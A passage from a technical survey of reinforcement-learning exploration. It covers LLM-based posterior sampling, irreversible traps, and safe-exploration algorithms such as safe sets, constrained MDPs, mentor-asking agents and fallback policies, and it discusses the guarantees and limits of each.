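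PSRL also shares a weakness of Thompson sampling. In Wordle, it guesses only words that could be the answer, so once it knows three of the five letters, it repeats them and tests only two new ones. Arumugam and Griffiths therefore built a version of information-directed sampling in which language models estimate the regret and information gain of each action. This version solved the code puzzle faster than PSRL.

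They also tested it on a bandit with ten actions and an eleventh whose small reward reveals which of the others is best. It found the ideal strategy every time, while PSRL did not. But the eleventh action has an expected reward of about 0.15, compared with 0.10 for each of the others, so a greedy agent would also have chosen that action.

The clearest failures came in RiverSwim, where swimming upstream often fails. Arumugam and Griffiths shortened the river from six states to three to save money. With GPT-4o, regret grew almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The model misread probabilities, planned badly, and sometimes dropped an essential transition from its notes. With o1-mini, the agent did about as well as ordinary PSRL, but adding a fourth state made it fail again. Its hypotheses kept assigning noticeable probability to transitions that don't exist, and even with an accurate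 hypothesis it often took the small reward downstream.

Both models date from 2024, so these failures are weak evidence about current models. For an environment this small, a short program can update the beliefs and find the best policy exactly. A language model is more useful for a task like customer service, where nobody can write down a formula for the beliefs. However, the quality of the model's first guesses then limits what the agent can find.

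## When exploring causes harm that cannot be undone

In the cases so far, an agent that gets a bad result loses some reward, corrects its estimate and does better next time. After an irreversible error, one whose loss no later behaviour can make up for, the agent may not get another attempt. A robot helicopter that crashes has learned which movement to avoid, but it can't fly again to use what it learned.

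### Why an untried trap looks attractive

Suppose a machine has a button that gives a reward of 0.5 each time it is pressed, and four levers that the agent has never tried. Three of the levers each give a reward of 0.4. The fourth breaks the machine, and after that every action gives a reward of 0. The best policy is to keep pressing the button, which earns a total reward of 500 over 1,000 steps. UCB1 starts by trying every action once, so it always breaks the machine within the first five steps.

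An optimistic agent that plans ahead, such as R-MAX, also pulls the harmful lever. If rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, it values an untried lever at 10, while pressing the button forever is worth only 5. The harmful lever keeps its high value as long as the agent hasn't pulled it.

Posterior sampling has a similar fault. Suppose there is only one lever, and the agent believes that it either raises the reward to 1 forever, with probability q, or breaks the machine. On each draw, the agent has probability q of sampling the good outcome and pulling the lever. Otherwise it presses the button, which reveals nothing about the lever, so q stays the same. With q = 0.5, the agent pulls the lever after two draws on average. Even with q = 0.01, it has a 95% chance of pulling it within 300 draws.

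The prior protects the agent only if q is far smaller than one divided by the number of draws. If q is one in a million, the chance that the agent pulls the lever at least once in 1,000 draws is 0.1%, but the designer must already know about the danger to choose such a prior. An agent that maximised its expected reward under the same beliefs would not pull the lever if q was below 0.5.

### Keeping a way back

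*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return to the starting state. A policy is safe at level 0.9 if an agent recalled at a random time could switch to a return policy that would bring it back with probability at least 0.9, given the agent's beliefs about the environment. Among the policies that meet the chosen level, the agent picks the one with the highest reward plus exploration bonus.

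A list of forbidden states and actions is not enough to define safety, because an action with a small risk may be acceptable once but not a thousand times. It is also not enough for a way back to exist in every environment the agent considers possible. If the way back is north in one and west in another, the agent may not know which to take.

The third definition uses the average of the possible environments. Suppose the door behind the agent either always opens or never opens, with equal odds. In the average environment it opens half the time, so at least one of 20 attempts will almost certainly succeed. In reality, all the attempts have the same result, so the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck. Averaging removes this correlation between attempts, which matters here as correlations between Q-values do.

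Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm therefore uses the average environment but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain transition, so that it never overestimates the agent's chance of getting home. This can make the algorithm too strict, and in one small example it doubles the estimated probability of failure.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated rover, using height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced the entropy of its height map in 15,000 steps.

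| Safety level | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. Requiring safety in the average environment, at level 0.98, worked just as badly. But too much caution also reduced learning, as the rover at level 0.98 learned only about a fifth as much as the one at 0.70. These figures come from a single area, although safety requirements also increased exploration in many small random grids.

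The algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the current position as home. The safety level therefore applies to each plan separately, and the total risk over many steps can be higher. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also requires a way back but needs less computation. It starts from a set of states already known to be safe, an approach the next section covers.

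### Destroyed or incapacitated

Low regret requires an agent to do well from the start. A weaker aim is for the agent to eventually act optimally from whatever position it has reached by then. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that even this aim is dangerous if the agent must achieve it in every computable environment, that is, every one whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy.

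Let V be the agent's expected discounted reward from now on, scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever gives V = 1. Let V\* be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same position. The definitions are:

- **Strong asymptotic optimality:** in every computable environment, V\* − V tends to 0 with probability 1.
- **Weak asymptotic optimality:** in every computable environment, the average of V\* − V over time tends to 0 with probability 1.

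An agent in an inescapable trap can satisfy both definitions, because no policy could do better from there.

The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1. An event is accessible to the agent if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some probability ε > 0. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

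If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, but it covers only situations that recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

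The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every plan infinitely often if the situation for it keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out some such plan only n times. There is a second computable environment that is identical until the agent carries out the plan once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever. Since the agent never carries out the plan again, it observes the same things and acts the same way in both environments. In the second environment it keeps passing up a value of 1 while its own value stays clearly below 1, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.

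If the plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.7% after 500 attempts, and it tends to zero as n grows.

### How much follows for practical agents

The theorem covers only agents that can't rule out any computable environment, and few practical agents meet that condition. Neither an epsilon-greedy agent nor a trained program that has stopped exploring will become optimal in every computable environment. The theorem also gives no timescale, so an agent might reach the end of its useful life long before the danger becomes likely.

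The theorem may not apply to a Bayes-optimal agent either, because such an agent may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that time never coming. At the start, trying the second action once and returning to the first if it fails has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent's probability that the second action will never give a reward is at least 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying. It may miss a reward of 1 forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

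An agent outside the scope of the theorem can still destroy itself, as UCB1 does with the levers. Cohen and colleagues also tested three asymptotically optimal agents on a ten-by-ten grid, where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. One agent used Thompson sampling, with a prior that gave each square a 25% chance of holding a trap. Any given square was therefore harmless in three quarters of the grids it sampled, and like the other two agents, it explored until it fell into a trap.

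### Committing or abstaining

If doing nothing is always safe, an agent can avoid harm by abstaining. Liaw and Plaut (2026) study when it should abstain in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, the agent sees an input x, which is a list of n numbers. It can abstain and receive a reward of 0, or commit, which means following a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

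The input 0 represents the most familiar situation, in which committing has a positive reward. The distance ‖x‖ from 0 measures how unfamiliar an input is. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their expected rewards for committing differ by at most L × d. An agent that abstains learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

Committing blindly in the first round can give infinite expected regret. Let the reward for committing be 1 − L‖x‖, and suppose the distance ‖x‖ is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, which is therefore infinite. The agent could have abstained for a reward of 0, so its regret in the first round is at least

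0 − (1 − L‖x‖) = L‖x‖ − 1

and the expected value of this is infinite. Later rounds can't make up for it, because the regret in a round is never negative.

This result depends on the average distance being infinite. If the average distance were 100 and L were 0.1, a blind first commitment would lose at most 10 on average.

Caution doesn't help when every input is far from anything familiar. Suppose there are T rounds, every input is at distance T from the nearest familiar one, and two worlds are equally likely. Committing gives 1 − LT in the harmful world and 1 in the helpful one. The agent observes the same things in both worlds until it first commits, so its probability p of ever committing is the same in both.

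If it does commit, it loses at least LT − 1 in the harmful world. If it never commits, it loses T in the helpful world. Its average regret over the two worlds is therefore at least

½ [p(LT − 1) + (1 − p)T]

which is at least half the smaller of LT − 1 and T, whatever p is. In at least one of the worlds, regret grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, the average regret is at least 499.5. (Liaw and Plaut's own last step multiplies by the smaller of p and 1 − p, which can be zero, but the weighted average above repairs the proof.)

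### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the underlying difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It is the choice described earlier between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

When an agent cannot reset or undo its actions, a useful guarantee needs some other assumption. Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining is safe, that committing is good in the most familiar situation, and that rewards change gradually between similar inputs, at a rate of at most L. Their algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the familiar input and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each one until the data show that committing is harmful there, so inside the ball it is as optimistic as UCB1. The ball limits the harm from this optimism, since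 a commitment inside it loses at most a little over L × ln T on average. For T = 10,000 and L = 1, that is about 9, whereas a commitment at distance T could lose almost 10,000.

With inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The second part is the cost of abstaining outside the ball. In the example with distances 2, 4, 8 and so on, ln T is 13.8 for a million rounds, so the agent abstains at distances of 16 or more, which make up 1/8 of the rounds. This share falls towards zero as T grows, so regret is sublinear even for the distribution that gave a blind agent infinite expected regret.

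The guarantee takes effect slowly. Even with n = 1 and all constants equal to 1, the first part falls below T only after about 25 million rounds. The algorithm also needs to know L and σ. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in every case. For example, a loss of 10,000 ruins a run of 10,000 rounds but matters little over a billion rounds.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can also learn about a danger from someone who knows about it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its actions whenever it would otherwise explore. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to ask the mentor. In the grid with traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked on about 6.7% of steps and collected more reward than both the mentor and the three agents that explored for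 themselves. In the limit, it performs at least as well as its mentor and almost never asks. Deferring to the mentor only makes exploration safe, and Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on a mistaken belief.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the agent's own choices cautious too. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible environments. It takes the most probable ones until their total probability reaches β, such as 95%, and finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among them. To decide whether to ask its mentor, it samples one environment and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and computes the value of following that mentor in that environment. It asks the mentor when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its own worst-case value is zero.

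This agent also matches its mentor in the limit, and its probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. If β is high enough, the agent is unlikely to be the first to cause any given event that has never happened before. The proof mirrors the argument about an imaginary heaven, but uses an environment that is identical to the true one until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Data gathered before the event cannot count against this environment. While it is among the environments the agent considers, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks.

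The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it, as long as a program within the agent's computing limits could detect it. The probability that the agent causes it can be as high as (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the imaginary environment. If that prior is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β = 0.99999999. The theorem applies equally to harmful and beneficial events, so it also limits the agent's chance of making a useful discovery before the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is impractical to compute, and their performance guarantees hold only in the limit.

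*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces beliefs about environments with a measure of similarity. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the agent must keep the product of the payoffs high. A payoff of 0.999 in every round gives a product of only 0.37 over 1,000 rounds.

They first prove that an agent cannot, in general, stay safe if it rarely asks the mentor for help. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own safe action. An agent that asks 1,000 times must guess in at least 9,000 sections. If L = 1, a wrong guess can carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the agent guesses wrong in half of those sections, its chance of surviving a million rounds is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor would certainly survive.

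The result is better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as policies that divide the inputs with a straight line, and the inputs are not too concentrated. The agent then predicts the mentor's action and looks for the most similar earlier case in which the mentor, when asked, chose that action. If that case is too different, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks occasionally at random to improve its predictions. Both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the fraction of rounds in which it asks tend to zero as T grows.

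The 2025 paper extends this method to MDPs with irreversible actions, no resets and infinitely many states. It measures regret against a mentor who starts in the same state and follows a separate path, so if the agent ends up in Hell, its regret includes all the reward it loses as a result. Regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from a logarithm in the regret, where T is the number of steps and n is the dimension of the states. For a million steps, this is about 32,000 when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10, so with ten dimensions the agent may need help more than half the time. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two states are, and Plaut and colleagues note that recognising unfamiliar inputs reliably is still a major open problem.

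### What caution costs

A mentor's time is expensive, and Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have one. Without a mentor, a cautious agent may forgo a lot of reward. In the helpful world of their second theorem, an agent that always abstains gets a reward of 0 in a situation where every commitment would have given it 1. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

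Agents can often train in a simulator, where someone can restore the state after a crash. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, build this into the learning algorithm. Their agent estimates how likely it is to return to its previous state within a set number of steps and lowers the value of actions that are hard to reverse. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the program puts the agent back where it was. In a small grid beside a cliff, this reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%. Removing components one at a time showed that most of the improvement came from the rollback, which is not available to a real robot that has gone over an edge.

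Plaut and colleagues object that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its laboratory training didn't include, and that trained models often behave unpredictably in such situations. The agent should therefore stay somewhat cautious after training, but the training is still useful. Cohen and colleagues compare the training to childhood, when parents try to ensure that a child might break an arm but not a neck. By the time the protection ends, the child should be able to recognise which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

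## Exploring within safety limits

An agent that starts somewhere safe can explore outwards in small steps. It takes only actions that would be safe in the worst plausible case, and among those it is optimistic about reward.

### Growing a safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, a method for bandit problems in which every result must stay above a threshold h. They tested it on movie recommendation and on therapeutic spinal cord stimulation, where a bad setting could hurt a patient. The agent starts with a few settings that it knows are safe, and a Gaussian process gives a lower and an upper bound on the result of each setting. As in Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent also knows L, the most that results can change per unit of distance. It may try a new setting x if some safe setting x′ satisfies

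(lower bound at x′) − L × (distance from x′ to x) ≥ h

Suppose the lower bound at x′ is 0.8, L is 0.5 and h is 0.5. Since 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, the agent can certify every setting within 0.6 of x′ as safe.

The upper bound shows where another measurement might help. If it is 1.2 at x′, more data could extend the certified distance to as much as 1.4. SafeOpt tries the most uncertain of the safe settings that might either enlarge the safe set or be the best. Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt converges to the best setting it can reach in this way. If a better region lies beyond an unsafe gap that is too wide, the agent never reaches it.

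The guarantee can fail if L is set too low. If the true value in the example were 1, a setting at distance 0.6 could give a result of 0.2, and the agent would still certify it. An L of 2 would be safe but would shrink the certified distance to 0.15. Users typically don't know L, as *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops L and certifies a setting if the Gaussian process's lower bound there is above the threshold. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes versions without L as popular. These versions still need an assumption about how quickly results can vary, but that assumption is now part of the Gaussian process.

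### States the agent can leave again

In an MDP, the agent also has to travel to each state it certifies as safe. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta and colleagues therefore require a path to the new state through safe states and, like Moldovan and Abbeel, a way back.

Gaussian processes are slow with large amounts of data, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of observations. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace them with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each state has its own running totals, and a new measurement changes only the totals of states within a distance λ. The work per measurement therefore stays constant. The error bound for a state is

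Lλ + (a noise term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n)

where n is the number of measurements nearby. The Lλ part never shrinks, because the average includes states up to λ away, whose values may differ. This also weakens the guarantee for the final policy. In the experiments L was 0.08, λ was 1 and γ was 0.99, so the theorem allows the policy to fall short of the best safe return by slightly more than 16. If rewards are at most 1, no return can exceed 100.

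On a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe, the new algorithm finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without entering an unsafe state. SNO-MDP, a method based on Gaussian processes, took 10.73 seconds and entered an unsafe state once. Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm certified nearly three times as many safe states, but their count of 1,979 exceeds the grid's 1,600 states. The algorithm needs more measurements than SNO-MDP, and for a real rover the extra driving could matter more than the ten seconds of computing it saves. The algorithm also assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads.

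### Limiting total cost

Some tasks need a limit on total harm rather than on harm at each step. In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a budget. Such a budget can permit rare disasters. For example, a policy that has a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 500 in the other 1% has an expected cost of 5, so it meets a budget of 10.

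Many algorithms apply the budget only to the final policy. Suppose the budget is a cost of 10 per episode. If the agent averages 50 over the first 200 episodes of training and 8 after that, its final policy is within the budget, but those first 200 episodes exceeded it by a total of 8,000.

Several optimistic algorithms guarantee that this excess grows no faster than √K, the same rate as their regret. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, showed that an agent can, with high probability, keep every episode's expected cost within the budget τ if it starts with a policy whose expected cost c₀ it knows to be below τ. Before each episode, the agent adds a bonus to its reward estimates and a safety margin to its cost estimates. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic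 cost is at most τ. Until its estimates are accurate enough to guarantee that such policies exist, it follows the initial policy.

The regret is of order H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c₀), so learning is slower when the slack τ − c₀ is smaller. The slack limits how often the agent can try an untested policy. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 10, the safe policy has a cost of 8 and an untested policy might have a cost of 20. The agent can choose the untested policy with probability 1/6, because 8 + 12/6 = 10. If the safe policy has a cost of 9.9, that probability falls to about 1/100. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that when an agent learns from fixed data, no algorithm can ensure zero violation unless some policy has slack.

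The safety margins are very wide in practice. For example, a problem might have ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, with a slack of 2 and a 5% chance of failure over 100 million episodes. Under the formulas of Liu and colleagues, the agent would follow its safe policy for about 32 million episodes before trying anything else, even if that policy takes the same path every time.

Their second algorithm is for an agent that knows the cost of some policy with slack but doesn't know which policy it is. This agent is optimistic about cost as well as reward, but it starts with a tighter budget and gradually relaxes it. Its total excess cost stays below a constant, however many episodes it runs. In the example above, that constant is at least of order 50 million. The total also lets a low-cost episode offset a high-cost one, which makes little sense if the high-cost episode destroyed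 the robot.

### A fallback policy and a learned model

These algorithms use tables, so they don't suit a robot with continuous positions and speeds. ActSafe (As and colleagues, 2025) learns a model of the environment instead. It first ignores reward and explores to enlarge the set of policies it can certify as safe, then looks for one that earns high reward. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that ActSafe's guarantee on reward covers only the final policy, so the agent may perform poorly while it explores.

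Their own algorithm, SOOPER, pursues reward from the start. It needs a cautious fallback policy, which can come from a simulator or from recorded data. An ensemble of neural networks predicts what each action will do, and the networks' disagreement measures the uncertainty. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It estimates the future cost of taking an action and then following the fallback policy. To make the estimate pessimistic, it adds a penalty at each step in proportion to the model's uncertainty.
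2. Before each real action, it adds this estimate to the cost so far. If the total is below the budget, it takes the action that its exploratory policy proposes. Otherwise it follows the fallback policy.
3. After the episode, it retrains the model on the new data.
4. It improves the exploratory policy in simulated episodes, with a bonus for uncertainty.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4. An action with a pessimistic future cost of 5 passes the check, because the agent could still switch to the fallback policy afterwards and expect to finish within the budget. An action with a pessimistic future cost of 7 fails, because the total would be 11.

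A simulated episode ends wherever the check would trigger the fallback policy, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. This teaches the agent to avoid triggering the fallback when a safe alternative earns more. When Wendl and colleagues removed these endings, the agent continued to incur high costs in two tasks.

They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode. Regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ is the most information that the data could provide about the environment. This bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which is true for very smooth environments but not for all. The theorems also assume that:

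- the fallback policy meets the budget in every environment that the initial model considers plausible,
- the true environment always stays within the model's error bounds,
- the agent knows limits on how complex the dynamics are and how quickly they, the rewards and the costs can change,
- the environment resets after each episode.

### Simulations and a real car

The main experiments used five simulated tasks, with fallback policies trained under different dynamics from those the agent later faced. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five and roughly matched or exceeded the reward of every other method that did so. It also stayed within the budget when the researchers randomly disturbed its actions by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The reported costs are averages over batches of episodes, usually 128, so individual episodes may have exceeded the budget.

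The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. SOOPER started from a fallback policy trained in a simulator. On average over five runs, it roughly doubled the reward and stayed within the cost budget throughout training. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's speed, so the car may have touched a tyre and still stayed within the budget.

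Wendl and colleagues also varied the size of the exploration bonus in a task where a cart swings up a pole. Average regret was lowest at an intermediate value. The agent explored too little to expand its safe region when the bonus was small, and kept visiting uncertain states even when this reduced its reward when the bonus was large. The choice mattered less as the number of episodes grew, because exploring too much reduces reward mainly in the early episodes. This result fits the regret theorem, but it comes from a single task and gives little guidance on the right value for another.

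### When the model is confident and wrong

SOOPER uses the same measure of uncertainty for its exploration bonus and its safety penalty. If the measure is too high, the agent relies on the fallback policy too often and learns slowly, but if it is too low, the agent can cause harm. Suppose the car reaches a wet patch unlike anything in its data, and every network in the ensemble predicts normal grip. Because the networks agree, the penalty is close to zero and a fast turn passes the check. By the time the cost appears, the car is already sliding and the fallback policy has to control it.

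As described earlier, an ensemble's predictions can agree where it has no data, even when they are wrong. In the experiments, a larger penalty on uncertainty made SOOPER keep to its budget more reliably, with little loss of reward. But a larger penalty doesn't help where the measured uncertainty is zero, because the penalty is a multiple of that uncertainty.

An error in a safe set can also persist. In the algorithm of Murali and colleagues, the interval for each state is the overlap of all its past intervals, so its lower bound can rise but never fall. If an early interval is too high, later measurements can't undo the certification, and the agent may use that state to certify its neighbours. The theorem limits the chance of any such error to 5% in their experiments, but only if L and the noise level are correct. SNO-MDP also has a safety proof, but it entered an unsafe state on the Martian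 grid. Murali and colleagues chose its settings themselves because they couldn't reproduce its earlier results with the published settings.

### Optimism about cost

An agent that is pessimistic about cost can get stuck, much as a greedy agent can, because it keeps avoiding a safe route whose cost it overestimates. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually costs 2, but it costs 20 in the 10% of episodes when a guard is present. The long route always costs 4. The average cost of the worst 5% of episodes must not exceed 5, which rules out the short route even though its overall average is 3.8.

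A cautious algorithm called WCSAC learned to take the long route in only three of ten runs. The new algorithm, ORAC, explores using an optimistic estimate of cost, which is the average of several networks' estimates minus a multiple of their spread. If the estimates for the long route average 6 with a spread of 1, the multiplier of 2 used in the maze gives an optimistic estimate of 4. That is below the limit, so the agent is more willing to try the route and find out its true cost. ORAC learned to take it in eight of ten runs. The researchers also placed a small extra reward in the maze to encourage exploring that route, which helped both algorithms somewhat.

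The advantage was smaller in larger tasks. In one, a simulated robot presses buttons while avoiding obstacles, and the limit on the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes was 10. ORAC earned a reward of 11.2 and WCSAC 10.1, a small difference given the variation between runs. Both exceeded the cost limit, ORAC at 12.7 and WCSAC at 11.4. In a simulation of a building's energy use, ORAC earned more than WCSAC and both met the limit. These figures describe the trained policies, not the harm done during training. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration.

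Optimism about cost is reasonable when a single violation is tolerable, such as an hour in a room that is too cold. It is a bad idea when an untried action could break the machine, as in the lever example. SOOPER's bonus offers another way out of the trap by sending the agent to uncertain places it can already visit safely. But this works only if the agent also learns something there about the places it can't yet visit.

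### What training itself costs

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) compares the return an agent achieves with the total cost it incurs during training. Many standard algorithms subtract λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is now a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. Different starting values of λ give different balances between return and training cost.

SHAPO changes the policy updates to get a better balance. Before each update, it finds a slightly different policy with worse expected performance and calculates the update direction from there. It does this because the agent is uncertain about its policy's parameters and should prepare for a bad case. Mani and colleagues work out the effect for a simple policy that draws actions from a normal distribution. With their settings, if a rare action three standard deviations from the mean turns out badly,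 the update is about 30% larger than usual. If the action turns out well, the update is about 24% smaller.

When added to existing algorithms in four simulated tasks, with five runs each, SHAPO reduced the safety cost during training, raised the return or did both. With the PIDLag algorithm, it improved the balance between return and cost for every starting value of λ tested. It also made episodes with very high costs rarer, although a simulated two-legged walker still fell in roughly 5% of episodes or more. SHAPO lengthened training from 85 to 100 minutes in one task.

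SHAPO doesn't guarantee safety during training, and the agent starts from a random policy, so some early harm is likely. The researchers also tuned SHAPO's two settings by trial and error while leaving those of the original algorithms fixed. The reported costs don't include the tuning runs, each of which would have caused more falls on a real robot.
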